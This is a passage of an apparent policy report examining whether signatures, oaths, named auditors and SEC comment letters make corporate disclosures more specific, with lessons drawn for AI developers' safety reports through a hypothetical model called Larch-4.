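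Many companies use sub-certifications, in which managers certify their part of the report to their superiors. A plant's accountant might certify that its sales figures are complete, the head of the division might then sign for all its plants, and the finance chief would rely on the divisions' certifications. If the developer of Larch-4 used this method, the engineer who ran the wet-lab test could certify that the 26% result matched the logs, and the head of safety could certify that the report included every test the company had to disclose. The chief executive would still have to sign the final certificate personally, because federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, forbid signing it under a power of attorney.

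A chain like this improves the signing executive's knowledge and should make errors less common, as spending on checks does in the illustrative model. If the report turns out to be wrong, the chain also gives the executive good evidence of innocence and makes it easier to blame someone else, because several subordinates had signed that the report was right. It fails completely if the managers lower down are helping with the fraud.

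The GAO's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) gives the SEC's estimate that certification would require an average of five hours and $1,125 per report for about 20,000 companies and funds. The SEC said officers would need this time to read the report and think critically about it. It assumed that companies already had procedures for gathering the information, so the estimate included no time or money for building a chain of signatures.

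Companies have some reason to take the procedures seriously even when their reports are accurate. According to Mondaq, the SEC has warned that it could charge a company for having inadequate disclosure controls even if no misleading disclosure resulted. Serious flaws in the controls could also help a plaintiff show recklessness in a fraud suit.

### How investors reacted to the first certificates

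If a sworn signature made accounts more believable, a company's shares should have risen when its executives signed and fallen if they missed the August 2002 deadline. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem tested this in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, using 688 companies with that deadline, and found neither effect. They also found no unusual trading volume or volatility, and concluded that certification had been a "non-event". Haslem, quoted by Yeager in *FSU researcher*, explained that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

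Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied only the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order. On the day they certified, their shares rose an average of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points more than expected from the market's movement.

Both results can be true, because the banks made up about 6% of the companies in the larger study. If they gained 30 to 60 basis points and the other companies gained nothing, the average across all 688 would be only two to four basis points. A typical share can move by 100 basis points in a day for no obvious reason, so an average that small would be almost impossible to detect.

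Banks may also have been different because outsiders have trouble judging the quality of a bank's loans, and because a bank can quickly change its mix of securities and trading positions. Hirtle found larger gains at banks with more risky lending and more liquid assets, which suggests that the certificate helped most at the banks investors knew least about. But banks also file public accounts with the Federal Reserve, whose examiners check some of the figures, so investors arguably had less reason to doubt a bank's honesty than an energy trader's.

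The gains came mainly from banks that certified before the deadline, and this timing is harder to explain. When the first two banks certified, other banks' shares rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, so there is little evidence that the early certifications reassured investors about the whole industry. Hirtle also found no evidence that the banks that were hardest to understand had certified early, which might have explained the pattern.

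A 2005 revision dropped a few companies that were not typical banks, leaving 40. In this version, Hirtle found a significant gain on certification day only among banks that signed at least five days early. After allowing for what investors may have learned from the first few signatures, she put the total gain at 85 to 100 basis points. She also found preliminary evidence that analysts' earnings forecasts for the banks varied less in the following year.

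Griffin and Lont disputed the finding that certification had made no difference outside banking. They measured how far share prices moved in either direction, and found unusually large movements when the SEC issued its order, when Congress passed the Act and when companies filed their first certificates. They criticised Bhattacharya and colleagues for including the days around certification in their measure of normal volatility, which makes a spike harder to see, and for not separating out days when companies announced earnings. However, larger movements could mean that investors were worried about the cost of the new rules. Griffin told the SEC that investors seemed uncertain and possibly confused about the rules, more so at smaller companies.

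*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive average returns for companies whose executives certified, which contradicts the result for the 688 companies. In *Stock Market Reaction to CEO Certification*, Zhang and Wiersema (2009) argue that the effect of certification depends on the chief executive's background, because investors find some signers more credible than others.

These studies offer weak evidence of a general gain and somewhat stronger evidence of a gain at banks. None measured whether the reports became more specific. The order applied to reports that companies had already published, so any gain came from investors placing more trust in mostly unchanged text.

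### Effects on reported earnings

If certification made executives more careful, they should have manipulated their companies' quarterly earnings less. One common method of manipulation uses accruals, the accounting entries that make up the difference between profit and cash flow. For instance, a company can raise this quarter's profit by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. Researchers estimate a company's normal level of accruals and treat a large deviation from it as a sign of manipulation.

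After certification began, abnormal quarterly accruals shrank at companies that had previously manipulated their earnings aggressively, but reporting quality got worse at those that had manipulated them little. Certification may have restrained the worst offenders, but their accruals might have shrunk without it, because companies with extreme accruals in one period tend to look more ordinary in the next. The same tendency would make the cleanest companies look worse.

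Another sign of manipulation is a company just meeting analysts' forecasts, since managers who are a cent short are tempted to inflate earnings. Mastrolia (2010), in *Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts*, found that companies did this less often in the second, third and fourth quarters after certification began. It is not obvious why the first quarter is not among them. A comparison of the years before and after 2002 also cannot isolate the effect of certification, because the same Act introduced new rules for auditors and boards, and executives had just watched Enron collapse.

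Some managers seem to have switched from accounting adjustments to what economists call real-activity manipulation. They can increase reported profit without a doubtful accounting entry by cutting research, postponing maintenance or offering discounts that pull next quarter's sales into this one. Vakkur, McAfee and Kipperman, in *The unintended effects of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002*, cite several studies, including one by Cohen, Dey and Lys, which suggest that companies made this switch and that the quality of their information did not improve overall.

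The switch makes sense because an executive who delays a research project to meet a forecast can truthfully certify the resulting profit, even though the delay may harm the company more than a generous accounting estimate would. In the rest of the report, an executive can similarly avoid certifying a doubtful number by using vague language instead.

### Enforcement and the Scrushy trial

Prosecutors got their first chance to test the criminal penalties on a chief executive in the case of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Birmingham, Alabama. The company had overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. According to an account from the University of Wollongong, its finance chief, Weston Smith, went to the authorities when he realised that the fraud was about to come out and that the new Act carried severe penalties. At least 17 former officers, including all five of the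 company's former finance chiefs, agreed to plead guilty to crimes that included false certification.

Smith's confession is the clearest example of the certificate's penalties prompting someone to disclose specific bad news. But he already expected to be caught, so the penalties may have affected when the fraud came to light more than whether it did. The case also shows that a chain of signatures can achieve little when so many of the signers are taking part in the fraud.

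The founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, pleaded not guilty. The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005) records that prosecutors charged him with 85 counts in November 2003 and replaced them with 58 in September 2004. By the time of the verdict, 36 counts remained, only one of them for false certification. CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reported that the jury acquitted him on all counts on 28 June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation.

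All five former finance chiefs had testified that Scrushy was involved. The Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005) quotes John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, who thought that a jury in any large neutral city would have convicted him quickly. Scrushy was a well-known philanthropist in Birmingham and hosted a Christian television programme there. Charna Sherman, a defence lawyer, took the verdict as proof that the Act was weaker than Congress intended.

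Coffee's explanation fits better with how the charge works. As The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* explains, jurors who believed that Scrushy knew about the fraud would have had little trouble finding that he had certified false accounts. Once they rejected the fraud charges, they had no basis for convicting him on the certification charge. Prosecutors could use his signature to prove that he had vouched for the reports, but they still had to prove what he knew when he signed.

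For the same reason, section 906 adds little to a prosecutor's options. An executive who knowingly certifies false accounts has usually committed securities fraud as well. Another part of the same Act punishes that fraud with up to 25 years in prison, five more than the maximum for wilful false certification. Four years after the Act passed, Madigan reported in *SOX* that only a handful of cases under it had reached court. Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 since, and mostly in extreme cases. In one, they alleged that the finance chief named on a certificate had not signed it and was not actually working as finance chief.

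The SEC has an easier task under section 302 because it does not always need to prove intent, but it has seldom used this advantage. Marc Steinberg, a law professor, and A.B. Steinberg, then a law student, report in *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs under its certification rule from 2020 to 2024. In fiscal 2023 and 2024 alone, the SEC filed 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds.

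In more than twenty years, the SEC had brought no cases based only on an officer's negligent certification, and apparently just one based only on a knowingly false one. It normally added the charge to a fraud case, and most of its targets ran small companies. The Steinbergs call this a deliberate policy choice. Deterrence could explain the low number of cases, but not why the SEC so rarely uses the charge by itself when it finds false reports, or why it concentrates on small companies.

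Because there is so little enforcement, much of the certificate's influence may come from fear of prosecution, or from any effect that signing has without a penalty, which psychologists have tested separately. Executives do seem to fear prosecution. Vakkur and colleagues surveyed 206 chief executives of large companies before July 2007 and concluded that executives' worry about incriminating themselves was part of the reason management had become more centralised, decisions more cautious and the role of auditors larger. The survey recorded executives' own perceptions, and its questions focused on the Act's unwanted effects.

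### When certification brings out bad news

The fourth clause provides the best evidence that certification produces specific disclosure. It required executives to evaluate their disclosure controls and publish a conclusion, and companies began to report problems they had previously kept private. For example, a company might report that it lacked staff who understood the tax rules or that a subsidiary could not reconcile its accounts.

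*Internal control weaknesses and information uncertainty* (Beneish, Billings and Hodder, 2008) studied 330 companies that disclosed internal control weaknesses under section 302, without an auditor's opinion on them. The companies' shares fell an average of 1.8% relative to what the market's movements would predict, and raising money from shareholders became more expensive for them. Investors evidently learned something new from the disclosures. A generic statement that controls might fail would be unlikely to have that effect, because any company can make it.

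Companies sometimes disclose a weakness alongside other bad news, such as poor earnings, which could account for part of the fall in their share prices. But prices also fell when there was no other bad news. Investors considered how severe the weakness was and how vaguely the company described it. There is some evidence that prices fell less when the disclosure reduced investors' uncertainty, which would give executives a modest reason to explain a problem clearly.

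The larger problem is that many companies disclosed nothing. Earlier research cited by the American Accounting Association (2017) found that only a minority of companies reported material weaknesses in time, and criticised regulators for failing to penalise the rest. The 1.8% fall, which amounts to $9 million for a company worth $500 million, helps explain their silence. It makes B, the benefit of being specific, negative in the illustrative model. Executives who expect the SEC to ignore them have a strong incentive to conclude that their controls are effective.

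The certification requirement led hundreds of companies to disclose real information, most likely because the SEC's rules made executives say specifically whether particular controls worked. Executives who had found a serious problem could not honestly certify that everything was fine. They could still have honestly signed a general description of the company's risks.

### Fixed wording and vague reports

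The certificate is itself boilerplate, because executives must use a prescribed text and the SEC forbids any change to the wording, even one that seems inconsequential. Ler, in *Certification of Principal Financial Officer*, certified a quarterly report of Freedom Holding Corp., and the chief executive Allgood (2022), in *Certification Pursuant to Rules 13a-14(a) and 15d-14(a)*, certified a different company's, but both had to use that text. Its clause on accuracy contains no name, date or number, so it would score zero on Hope and colleagues' measure of specificity.

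Uniform wording prevents executives' lawyers from adding exceptions until little of the certificate remains. It also lets a regulator see immediately whether an executive has refused to vouch for something. The drawback is that an executive signs the same certificate whether the report is excellent or useless.

Suppose the chief executive of Larch-4's developer had to sign a section 302 certificate for a report containing only the generic sentence that the company tests its models and "appl[ies] appropriate safeguards". That sentence is true if the company does test them and its safeguards are reasonable. The executive's staff may have passed the 26% result up accurately through every sub-certification, so that the executive knows the exact figure. The report could still omit the figure, leaving readers unaware of it, and the certificate would be accurate unless another rule required the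 figure or its absence made the sentence misleading.

The SEC's explanation of the 2002 rule supports this reading. The SEC wrote that officers should use existing disclosure standards to judge whether a report is complete, and that certification was not meant to make quarterly reports as extensive as annual ones. A company that could lawfully omit a detail before 2002 could therefore still omit it afterwards.

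Section 906 would be hard to enforce against boilerplate. It requires officers to certify that the report fully complies with the reporting rules, and the SEC has told companies to avoid boilerplate in their risk factors. A prosecutor could therefore argue that an executive who knowingly approved generic risk factors had certified a report that did not comply. But the SEC's rule discourages generic risks without banning them, and the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive knew the text broke the law. In the model's terms, the chance that anyone imposes a penalty for vagueness is close to zero.

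The same need to prove knowledge limits how far section 906 should push companies towards vagueness. An executive who publishes a precise figure in good faith commits no crime if it turns out to be wrong, so in theory the penalty for an honest error hardly changes. Nervous executives may not be reassured. Vakkur and colleagues describe companies disclosing trivial bookkeeping weaknesses to avoid lawsuits, and cite evidence that the average annual report from companies in the Dow Jones index doubled in length over about six years.

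Badawi and Baker found that the factual share of risk factors fell, even though chief executives were certifying the reports throughout the decline. The text might have become even vaguer without certification, but there is no comparable group of companies whose executives did not sign to check this against.

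## Signatures and oaths without a penalty behind them

In the illustrative model, a signature matters mainly because it raises the penalty for a false statement. Supporters of signatures often also expect people who sign a document to feel responsible for it and take more care, even if nobody is likely to punish a mistake. The Sarbanes-Oxley certificates provide no test of this idea, because the executives who sign them also face criminal penalties. Better evidence comes from a British reporting law with almost no sanctions, experiments in which people could cheat for small sums, and rules that identified auditors by name.

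### Directors' signatures under the Modern Slavery Act

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 applies to businesses that operate in the UK and have an annual turnover of at least £36 million. Each must publish a yearly statement of what it has done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of its operations and supply chains. A company's board must approve the statement and a director must sign it. Under the government's guidance, *Publish an annual modern slavery statement*, the statement should include the director's name, job title and the date, but does not need a physical signature.

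The Act leaves the content of a statement almost entirely to the company. It lists six topics that a statement may cover, but the law firm Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act* points out that a company can lawfully address none of them. According to the official notes to the *Modern Slavery Act 2015* (2015), a company can even comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but DLA Piper's *UK modern slavery reporting* (2026) says there has never been any enforcement action.

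The government relied on publicity instead. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Modern Slavery Act Five Years of Reporting* (2021), which draws on a registry of more than 16,000 statements, explains that transparency was supposed to start a "race to the top", with companies competing to do more about slavery.

About 88% of the 350 largest listed companies had a statement in the first year. In 2022 the FRC, which regulates British auditors, published a review by Lancaster University of 100 companies listed in London. According to PQ Magazine, the review found that one in ten had no statement and that only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read. The statements often contained boilerplate. A quarter of the companies reported results for any measure of whether their efforts were working, and 12% confirmed that they had used such results to make decisions.

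A director's signature was therefore not enough to produce specific text, even though the signer risked little by being specific. These reviews cannot show whether the signature helped, because the law required one on every statement, so there were no unsigned statements to compare. They are still relevant to safety reports, because directors often sign documents that staff and lawyers drafted. If Larch-4's developer had to publish a signed statement on the same terms, it could leave out the wet-lab test.

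The UK government now wants to make the content of modern slavery statements compulsory. Under the Immigration and Asylum Bill, introduced on 30 June 2026, companies would have to report on prescribed topics, including risk assessments, training and the effectiveness of their policies, according to Linklaters' *UK government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties for modern slavery reporting*. Official guidance became more detailed in 2025, but CMS's *Significant reforms to modern slavery reporting requirements* notes that companies did not have to follow it.

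Under the bill, the maximum penalty would be £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of £5 billion could face a penalty of £50 million. In *What reforms to the Modern Slavery Act mean for organisations*, Reed Smith expects enforcement to begin with the 2027 reporting year. The penalty would give companies a reason to cover every topic, but they could still do so in generic language unless the authorities treated a generic paragraph as a failure to report.

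In November 2026, business secretary Reynolds (2026) told Parliament in *Responsible Business Conduct* that the existing framework relied too heavily on voluntary action and reporting. He promised a separate law requiring businesses with a turnover above £350 million to identify and address human rights abuses in their supply chains.

### Signing at the top of a form

Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of a signature by letting people cheat. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. The proposed explanation was that signing first made people think about honesty before they had a chance to lie.

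The paper had three experiments. In the first, 101 participants solved puzzles, then reported their earnings and travel expenses on a mock tax form. One group signed at the top, another signed at the bottom and a third saw no declaration. The second experiment, with 60 participants, compared only the top and bottom positions. In the third, 13,488 car insurance customers reported their odometer readings, which they had a reason to understate. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 26,100 miles since their last report, compared with 23,700 for those who signed at the bottom.

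Governments around the world tried to apply the 2012 finding that people cheat less when they sign a form at the beginning rather than the end. Then three researchers who wanted to extend it to online forms kept finding no effect, and joined the original authors to repeat the first experiment with 1,235 people. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 participants in total, none of which found that signing first reduced cheating. In the repeat of the original experiment, the two groups' reported performance differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.05 in the 2012 paper.

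They also noticed that, before the experiment began, the insurance customers who would sign at the bottom had driven an average of 15,000 miles more than the others. Random assignment should have made the two groups nearly equal. Other researchers later presented evidence that the data were fabricated. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to *Living #100*, a note by one of the original authors (Mazar, 2023).

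The failed replication shows that moving a signature is unlikely to help, but most of the studies compared two groups that both signed. Kristal and colleagues explicitly made no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. They compared signing at the bottom with not signing twice and found no difference. This is weak evidence, but it is relevant to executives, who normally sign a report after someone else has finished it.

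### How the wording of an oath affects honesty

Oaths have more support. In an experiment reported in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% when researchers offered future managers a truth-telling oath to sign. The effect was much stronger for lies told at the other player's expense than for lies that benefited both players. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a much smaller average reduction in dishonesty across several studies (0.13 standard deviations). In one of those studies, the oath made people less honest.

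Some of this variation could come from differences in the oaths. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 oaths in one study of 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money in a sorting task and reported their earnings. A 35% "tax" on the reported amount went to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by reporting less. One group took no oath, and each of the others agreed to a different text by ticking a box or retyping it.

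Participants without an oath reported 82.3% of their income on average, and those with one reported 86.2%. Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased the share of income reported compared with no oath.

| Content of the oath | Income reported | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 21.9% |
| Will give honest information in this study (the basic oath) | 85.0% | 18.1% |
| Will be honest about final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 11.6% |
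| Understands that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 12.0% |
| Swears upon their honour | 84.5% | 18.5% |
| Is an honest person | 84.7% | 17.9% |
| Wants to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 21.2% |

The most effective oath named exactly what people might lie about, and it nearly halved the lost tax. Appeals to honour, character and trust achieved little. Retyping an oath made no significant difference overall, but people who retyped the most effective one reported 92.4% of their income, compared with 86.9% for those who ticked a box. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that precise wording works because it removes ambiguity that people could use to excuse a lie.

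The evidence for precise wording is weaker than it looks in the table. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the other 20 oaths did significantly better than the basic one. They also did not test the same sentences as reminders without a promise, so participants may have responded more to a clearer rule than to making a promise. In the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*, Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, recommends specific wording but warns that generalising from the game to real tax evasion is difficult.

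The results are even harder to generalise to a safety report. Each player knew the true figure, reported it alone and personally kept the money from a lie. Players also had to report a number, so they could not give a vague answer such as "an appropriate amount". The experiments therefore measured honesty but not specificity. A developer's lawyers can draft a safety report that contains neither a false statement nor a specific figure.

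The experiments suggest that a certificate would work better if it were more specific. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an officer certifies that a whole report contains no material falsehood. That is closer to the basic oath than to the oath about income from the sorting task. An officer of Larch-4's developer could instead certify that the report includes the result of every wet-lab run completed before release. This narrower promise would leave less room for self-deception and would require the company to publish the results.

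### Audit partners who sign by name

A company's audit is closer to a safety report because a team does the work under one senior person, the engagement partner. Traditionally the partner signed only the firm's name. ICAEW's *Shareholder involvement identifying the audit partner* describes how a UK working party split over a proposal to make partners sign their own names. Some members thought this would make partners more diligent.

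The UK adopted the signature requirement for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found fewer signs of earnings manipulation in the first year: abnormal accruals declined and fewer companies reached an earnings threshold. More companies received a qualified audit report, in which the auditor states a reservation about the accounts. Audit fees rose. The results were generally similar when they compared British companies with companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe.

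Other studies of signatures disagree. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, found that the same reform made no substantial difference in the Netherlands. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compared British companies with those in four European markets that already required signatures, and found that earnings manipulation rose in the UK after the rule. The British rule took effect during a financial crisis that hit countries differently, so the choice of comparison countries could easily change the result.

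In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, proposed a similar rule. It argued that the act of signing would make partners feel more accountable, and pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications as a precedent. Accounting firms objected that partners were already accountable and would face more lawsuits. Under the PCAOB's eventual compromise, the partner still signs the firm's name, but since 31 January 2017 firms have had to name the partner in a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing.

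*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees both rose in the rule's first year. But quality may have been improving anyway. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) checked this with two comparison groups: companies that had already been identifying their audit partners at shareholder meetings, and companies whose audit reports came out just before the rule took effect. It found no significant effect on eight of nine measures of quality. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the first group, but not relative to the second.

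Because a null result can mean that a study was too small to find an effect, Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large a fall in abnormal accruals their data could have missed. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Carcello and Li had estimated a fall of 0.041 in the UK, more than twice the largest fall within that range. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), early studies also found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared.

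Together, the studies offer only weak support for an effect of personal signatures on the quality of the work. The difference between signing and being named cannot fully explain their results, because the Dutch partners signed too. American auditors were also already exposed to lawsuits and inspections, so naming them may have had little further effect.

For a safety report, the nearest equivalent to an engagement partner is the person who led the testing, since a chief executive is much further from the evidence. Audit reports use largely standard wording, so researchers mostly judged the accounts rather than the reports' text. The rise in qualified reports in the UK comes closest to showing that a signature made a document more informative. The equivalent in a safety report would be a head of testing who insists on stating that the wet-lab test was too short to support the company's conclusion.

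### Accountability for process and for outcomes

Psychological research on accountability helps explain these mixed results. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments and found that expecting to justify their judgments to someone else improved people's judgment only under certain conditions.

The effect of accountability depends partly on what people have to justify. Having to explain how they reached a decision, known as process accountability, tends to make them consider the evidence more evenly. Having to answer for how the decision turned out, known as outcome accountability, can make them stick to a failing course of action because abandoning it would mean admitting a mistake.

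People who learn in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know tend to anticipate objections and criticise their own reasoning. People who learn this only after committing themselves are more likely to look for arguments that justify what they did, which Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they often shift their position towards it.

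Auditors can react defensively too. Earlier research cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that pressure can make auditors judge more cautiously and perform more extensive procedures, which raises the cost of an audit without necessarily making it more effective. A theoretical model they cite also predicts that partners whose names become public will collect more evidence and report more conservatively than is optimal.

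A signature on a finished safety report is likely to produce the defensive kind of accountability. By then the developer has usually decided to release the model, and the signer expects blame mainly if something goes wrong. Lawyers reviewing the draft have a similar reason to remove anything that could look bad after an accident. The experiments in the review mostly tested individuals, so they cannot show how much a legal team would strengthen this tendency.

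Process accountability would have to start before the tests. The head of testing for Larch-4 could learn at the outset that an outside expert would later ask why the threshold was 40%, which runs the team had excluded and who had disagreed with the conclusion. The team would then have a reason to record those details as it worked. The company would still have to decide whether to publish them.

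## SEC comment letters that ask companies to be more specific

SEC staff already question listed companies somewhat as that outside expert would. In comment letters, they query a passage in a filing and ask the company to explain or revise it, and they can ask the company to publish its answers. Staff can query a passage simply because they find it unclear, even if it isn't false.

### How a review works

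The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reviews filings through nine offices, each covering particular industries. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires it to give every reporting company some level of review at least once every three years, and it reviews many companies more often. It also selects filings for share offerings, mergers and shareholder votes to review. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), the division keeps its selection criteria secret. A company therefore can't easily limit careful drafting to the years when its filings will be reviewed.

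A review goes roughly as follows:

1. Staff decide how much to read. They may go through the whole filing, only the financial statements and the discussion of them, or only particular items.
2. If they have questions, they send a letter. They can ask for a private explanation, an amendment to the filing, or different text in a future one. Many reviews end without a letter.
3. The company answers each comment. It can revise the text or argue that no change is necessary, and it can appeal as far as the division's director.
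4. Staff read the reply and any new text, and may write again.
5. Once the company has resolved every comment, staff confirm that the review is over. At least 20 business days later, the SEC publishes the letters and replies on EDGAR, its online database of filings.

The SEC began publishing its comment letter correspondence with companies in May 2005. It originally waited at least 45 days before publishing, but shortened the delay from the start of 2012 (SEC, 2011).

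The fourth step matters because a company's first revision is often minimal. In one merger review, SEC staff commented on a draft in June 2024, received an amended version in July, and then told the company to "further revise" passages it had already changed in response to their first comment. In the same letter, the staff invited the company to explain its reasons if it thought a comment did not apply.

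SEC staff have the most leverage over a company that wants to sell shares, because it normally has to resolve their comments before the offering can proceed. They have less leverage over an annual report, which is already public when they read it. A large company that leaves an important comment unresolved for long enough has to disclose that in its next annual report, which is embarrassing but does not stop it from doing business.

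### What staff ask about AI

Bloomberg Law's *SEC Warns Companies Against 'Boilerplate' Disclosures on AI* (2024) reported that Cicely LaMothe, then a senior official in the division, told companies in December 2024 to avoid boilerplate about AI and describe the risks to their own business. Her staff had already been writing letters on the subject for several years. *SEC Comment Letter Trend*, by Mogilevich, Ho and colleagues at the law firm Orrick, collected 92 comments about AI that staff had sent to 56 companies since 2021. Some comments covered more than one subject, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

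| Subject | Share of comments | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|
| How the company uses AI, and the risks | 61% | Explain how a product with "extensive AI skill sets" uses AI |
| Unsupported claims | 30% | Give the source for a claim to be a leader in AI |
| Definitions | 17% | Explain why the software counts as AI and not just an algorithm |
| Whether AI is material to the business | 10% | Say which "unfavorable developments" could hurt the company |
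| Other subjects, such as data and testing | 34% | Explain how the company validated its algorithms, and how often it does so |

One company, which aimed to become a leader in conversational AI, told investors it was well placed to benefit from growing demand "by offering a unique and cutting-edge solution that leverages AI". A court would probably dismiss this statement as puffery, but SEC staff asked whose belief it reflected and told the company to explain the basis for it or revise it. In another comment about conversational AI, staff asked a company to "clearly distinguish current technological capabilities from future aspirational capabilities" and describe the work that remained.

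A revision that satisfied both comments might read like this (the details are invented):

> Our management believes that demand for automated customer service will grow, based on enquiries from 14 retailers since January. Our software answers typed questions about deliveries. It cannot yet handle speech, which we plan to test with two retailers next year.

A reader can check most of that. But the company could also have satisfied the first comment by deleting its claim, since staff let it either support the claim or change it. A letter can therefore remove boilerplate without adding anything specific.

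Some requests are generic. SEC staff told one company to add a risk factor on the material risks of using generative AI "as appropriate". A lawyer could comply by copying a paragraph from another company's report. The request about validation is much better because the company has to describe something it did. It is also the closest of these examples to a question about a safety report.

### Why staff can object to vagueness

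SEC staff can send a comment letter without proving any of the things a shareholder must prove in a fraud suit. The Division of Corporation Finance looks for disclosure that is "materially deficient in explanation or clarity", so staff can question a statement for the same vagueness that protects it in court.

SEC staff can also ask for information that the company has not published. Suppose Larch-4's developer were a listed company and its annual report said only that it tests its models and applies appropriate safeguards. Staff could ask which tests it ran, what result would have made it postpone release, and how close the model came to that result. The developer could argue that investors don't need the answer, but it could not safely give a false one, because lying to a federal agency is a crime. Once staff had seen the 26% result and the 40% threshold, they could ask why the annual report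 included neither.

In the illustrative model, a comment letter provides the missing penalty for vagueness. With $15,000 spent on checks and L at $1 million, the expected penalty, qV, had to exceed $13,000 before the writer preferred the specific sentence. If staff review the company once every three years and would question this sentence in one review out of ten, q is about 3.3% a year, and V would have to be over $390,000. Answering one comment costs much less than that, so the prospect of a letter should not change what the company initially writes.

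After the letter arrives, the company must choose again, knowing that staff will read the result. If it repeats the generic sentence, q is close to 100%, so V only has to exceed $13,000. Another round of lawyers' fees could reach that amount, and a delayed share offering could cost far more. Under the model, letters should therefore have a strong effect on the companies that receive them and a weak effect on everyone else.

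Hutton and colleagues (2022) found that SEC reviews increased the likelihood of private suits against companies. This may be because plaintiffs can see from a published comment letter where the disclosure was weak.

### SpaceX's 56 comments

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went through this process in 2026. It sent the SEC *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1* (2026) on 30 March, and staff replied with 56 comments on 24 April. The company submitted a second confidential draft on 7 May, filed a public version on 20 May and listed its shares on 12 June. The SEC released the correspondence on 13 July.

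Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*, compare this with a sample of 50 recent offerings, in which the first letter contained 22 comments on average and 45 at most. SpaceX is an unusually complicated company, though. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had received 55 comments, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba had received 86.

Before the letters were public, Usvyatsky and McKenna compared SpaceX's first draft with its public filing and tried to guess what staff had asked about. The letters confirmed several of their guesses. Staff had asked about the number of monthly active users, the risk factors, shareholders' rights, tax and how long the company expected its equipment to last, and SpaceX had changed its text on all of these. National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) describes some of the changes, including more detail on arbitration and other restrictions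 on shareholders' ability to sue, and revised expected useful lives for certain AI-related assets.

SpaceX might have made some of these changes anyway, as its lawyers were still working on the document. But within weeks of the staff's first letter, it revised its text on the subjects they had raised, so the letters probably caused many of the changes. Other comments led to no change in the text. Staff asked repeatedly why the company did not present monthly users and similar measures, which suggests that its first answer did not satisfy them.

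Apart from the risk factors, these subjects concern the company's accounts, users and shareholders' rights, which is natural for a regulator whose job is to protect investors. So SEC staff would probably have asked about a dangerous-capability test only if they thought the result could affect the share price.

### Evidence from larger samples

Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson (2017), in *SEC Comment Letters and Firm Disclosure*, and Johnston and Petacchi (2017), in *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, both found that investors tended to have better information about companies after SEC staff sent those companies comment letters. Neither result is specifically about risk factors. Simple before-and-after comparisons can also overstate the letters' effect, because staff write to companies whose disclosure looks poor, and some of those companies would probably have improved anyway.

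The dissertation *Relative Risk Revisions and SEC Scrutiny* finds that SEC staff learn from share prices which companies' risks deserve attention, and that companies that received a letter about risk factors as a result disclosed more about their risks the following year. The added disclosure could still be boilerplate, so the finding is encouraging mainly because investors then changed their assessment of those companies' risks by less, as one would expect if the new text were informative.

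Letters also affect companies that never receive one. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies changed their risk factor disclosures after SEC staff wrote to industry leaders or other peers. They measured changes in the text with cosine similarity, which is highest when two documents use the same words in the same proportions. This spillover matters for a regulator with a small staff, since one letter to a prominent company can influence companies across its industry.

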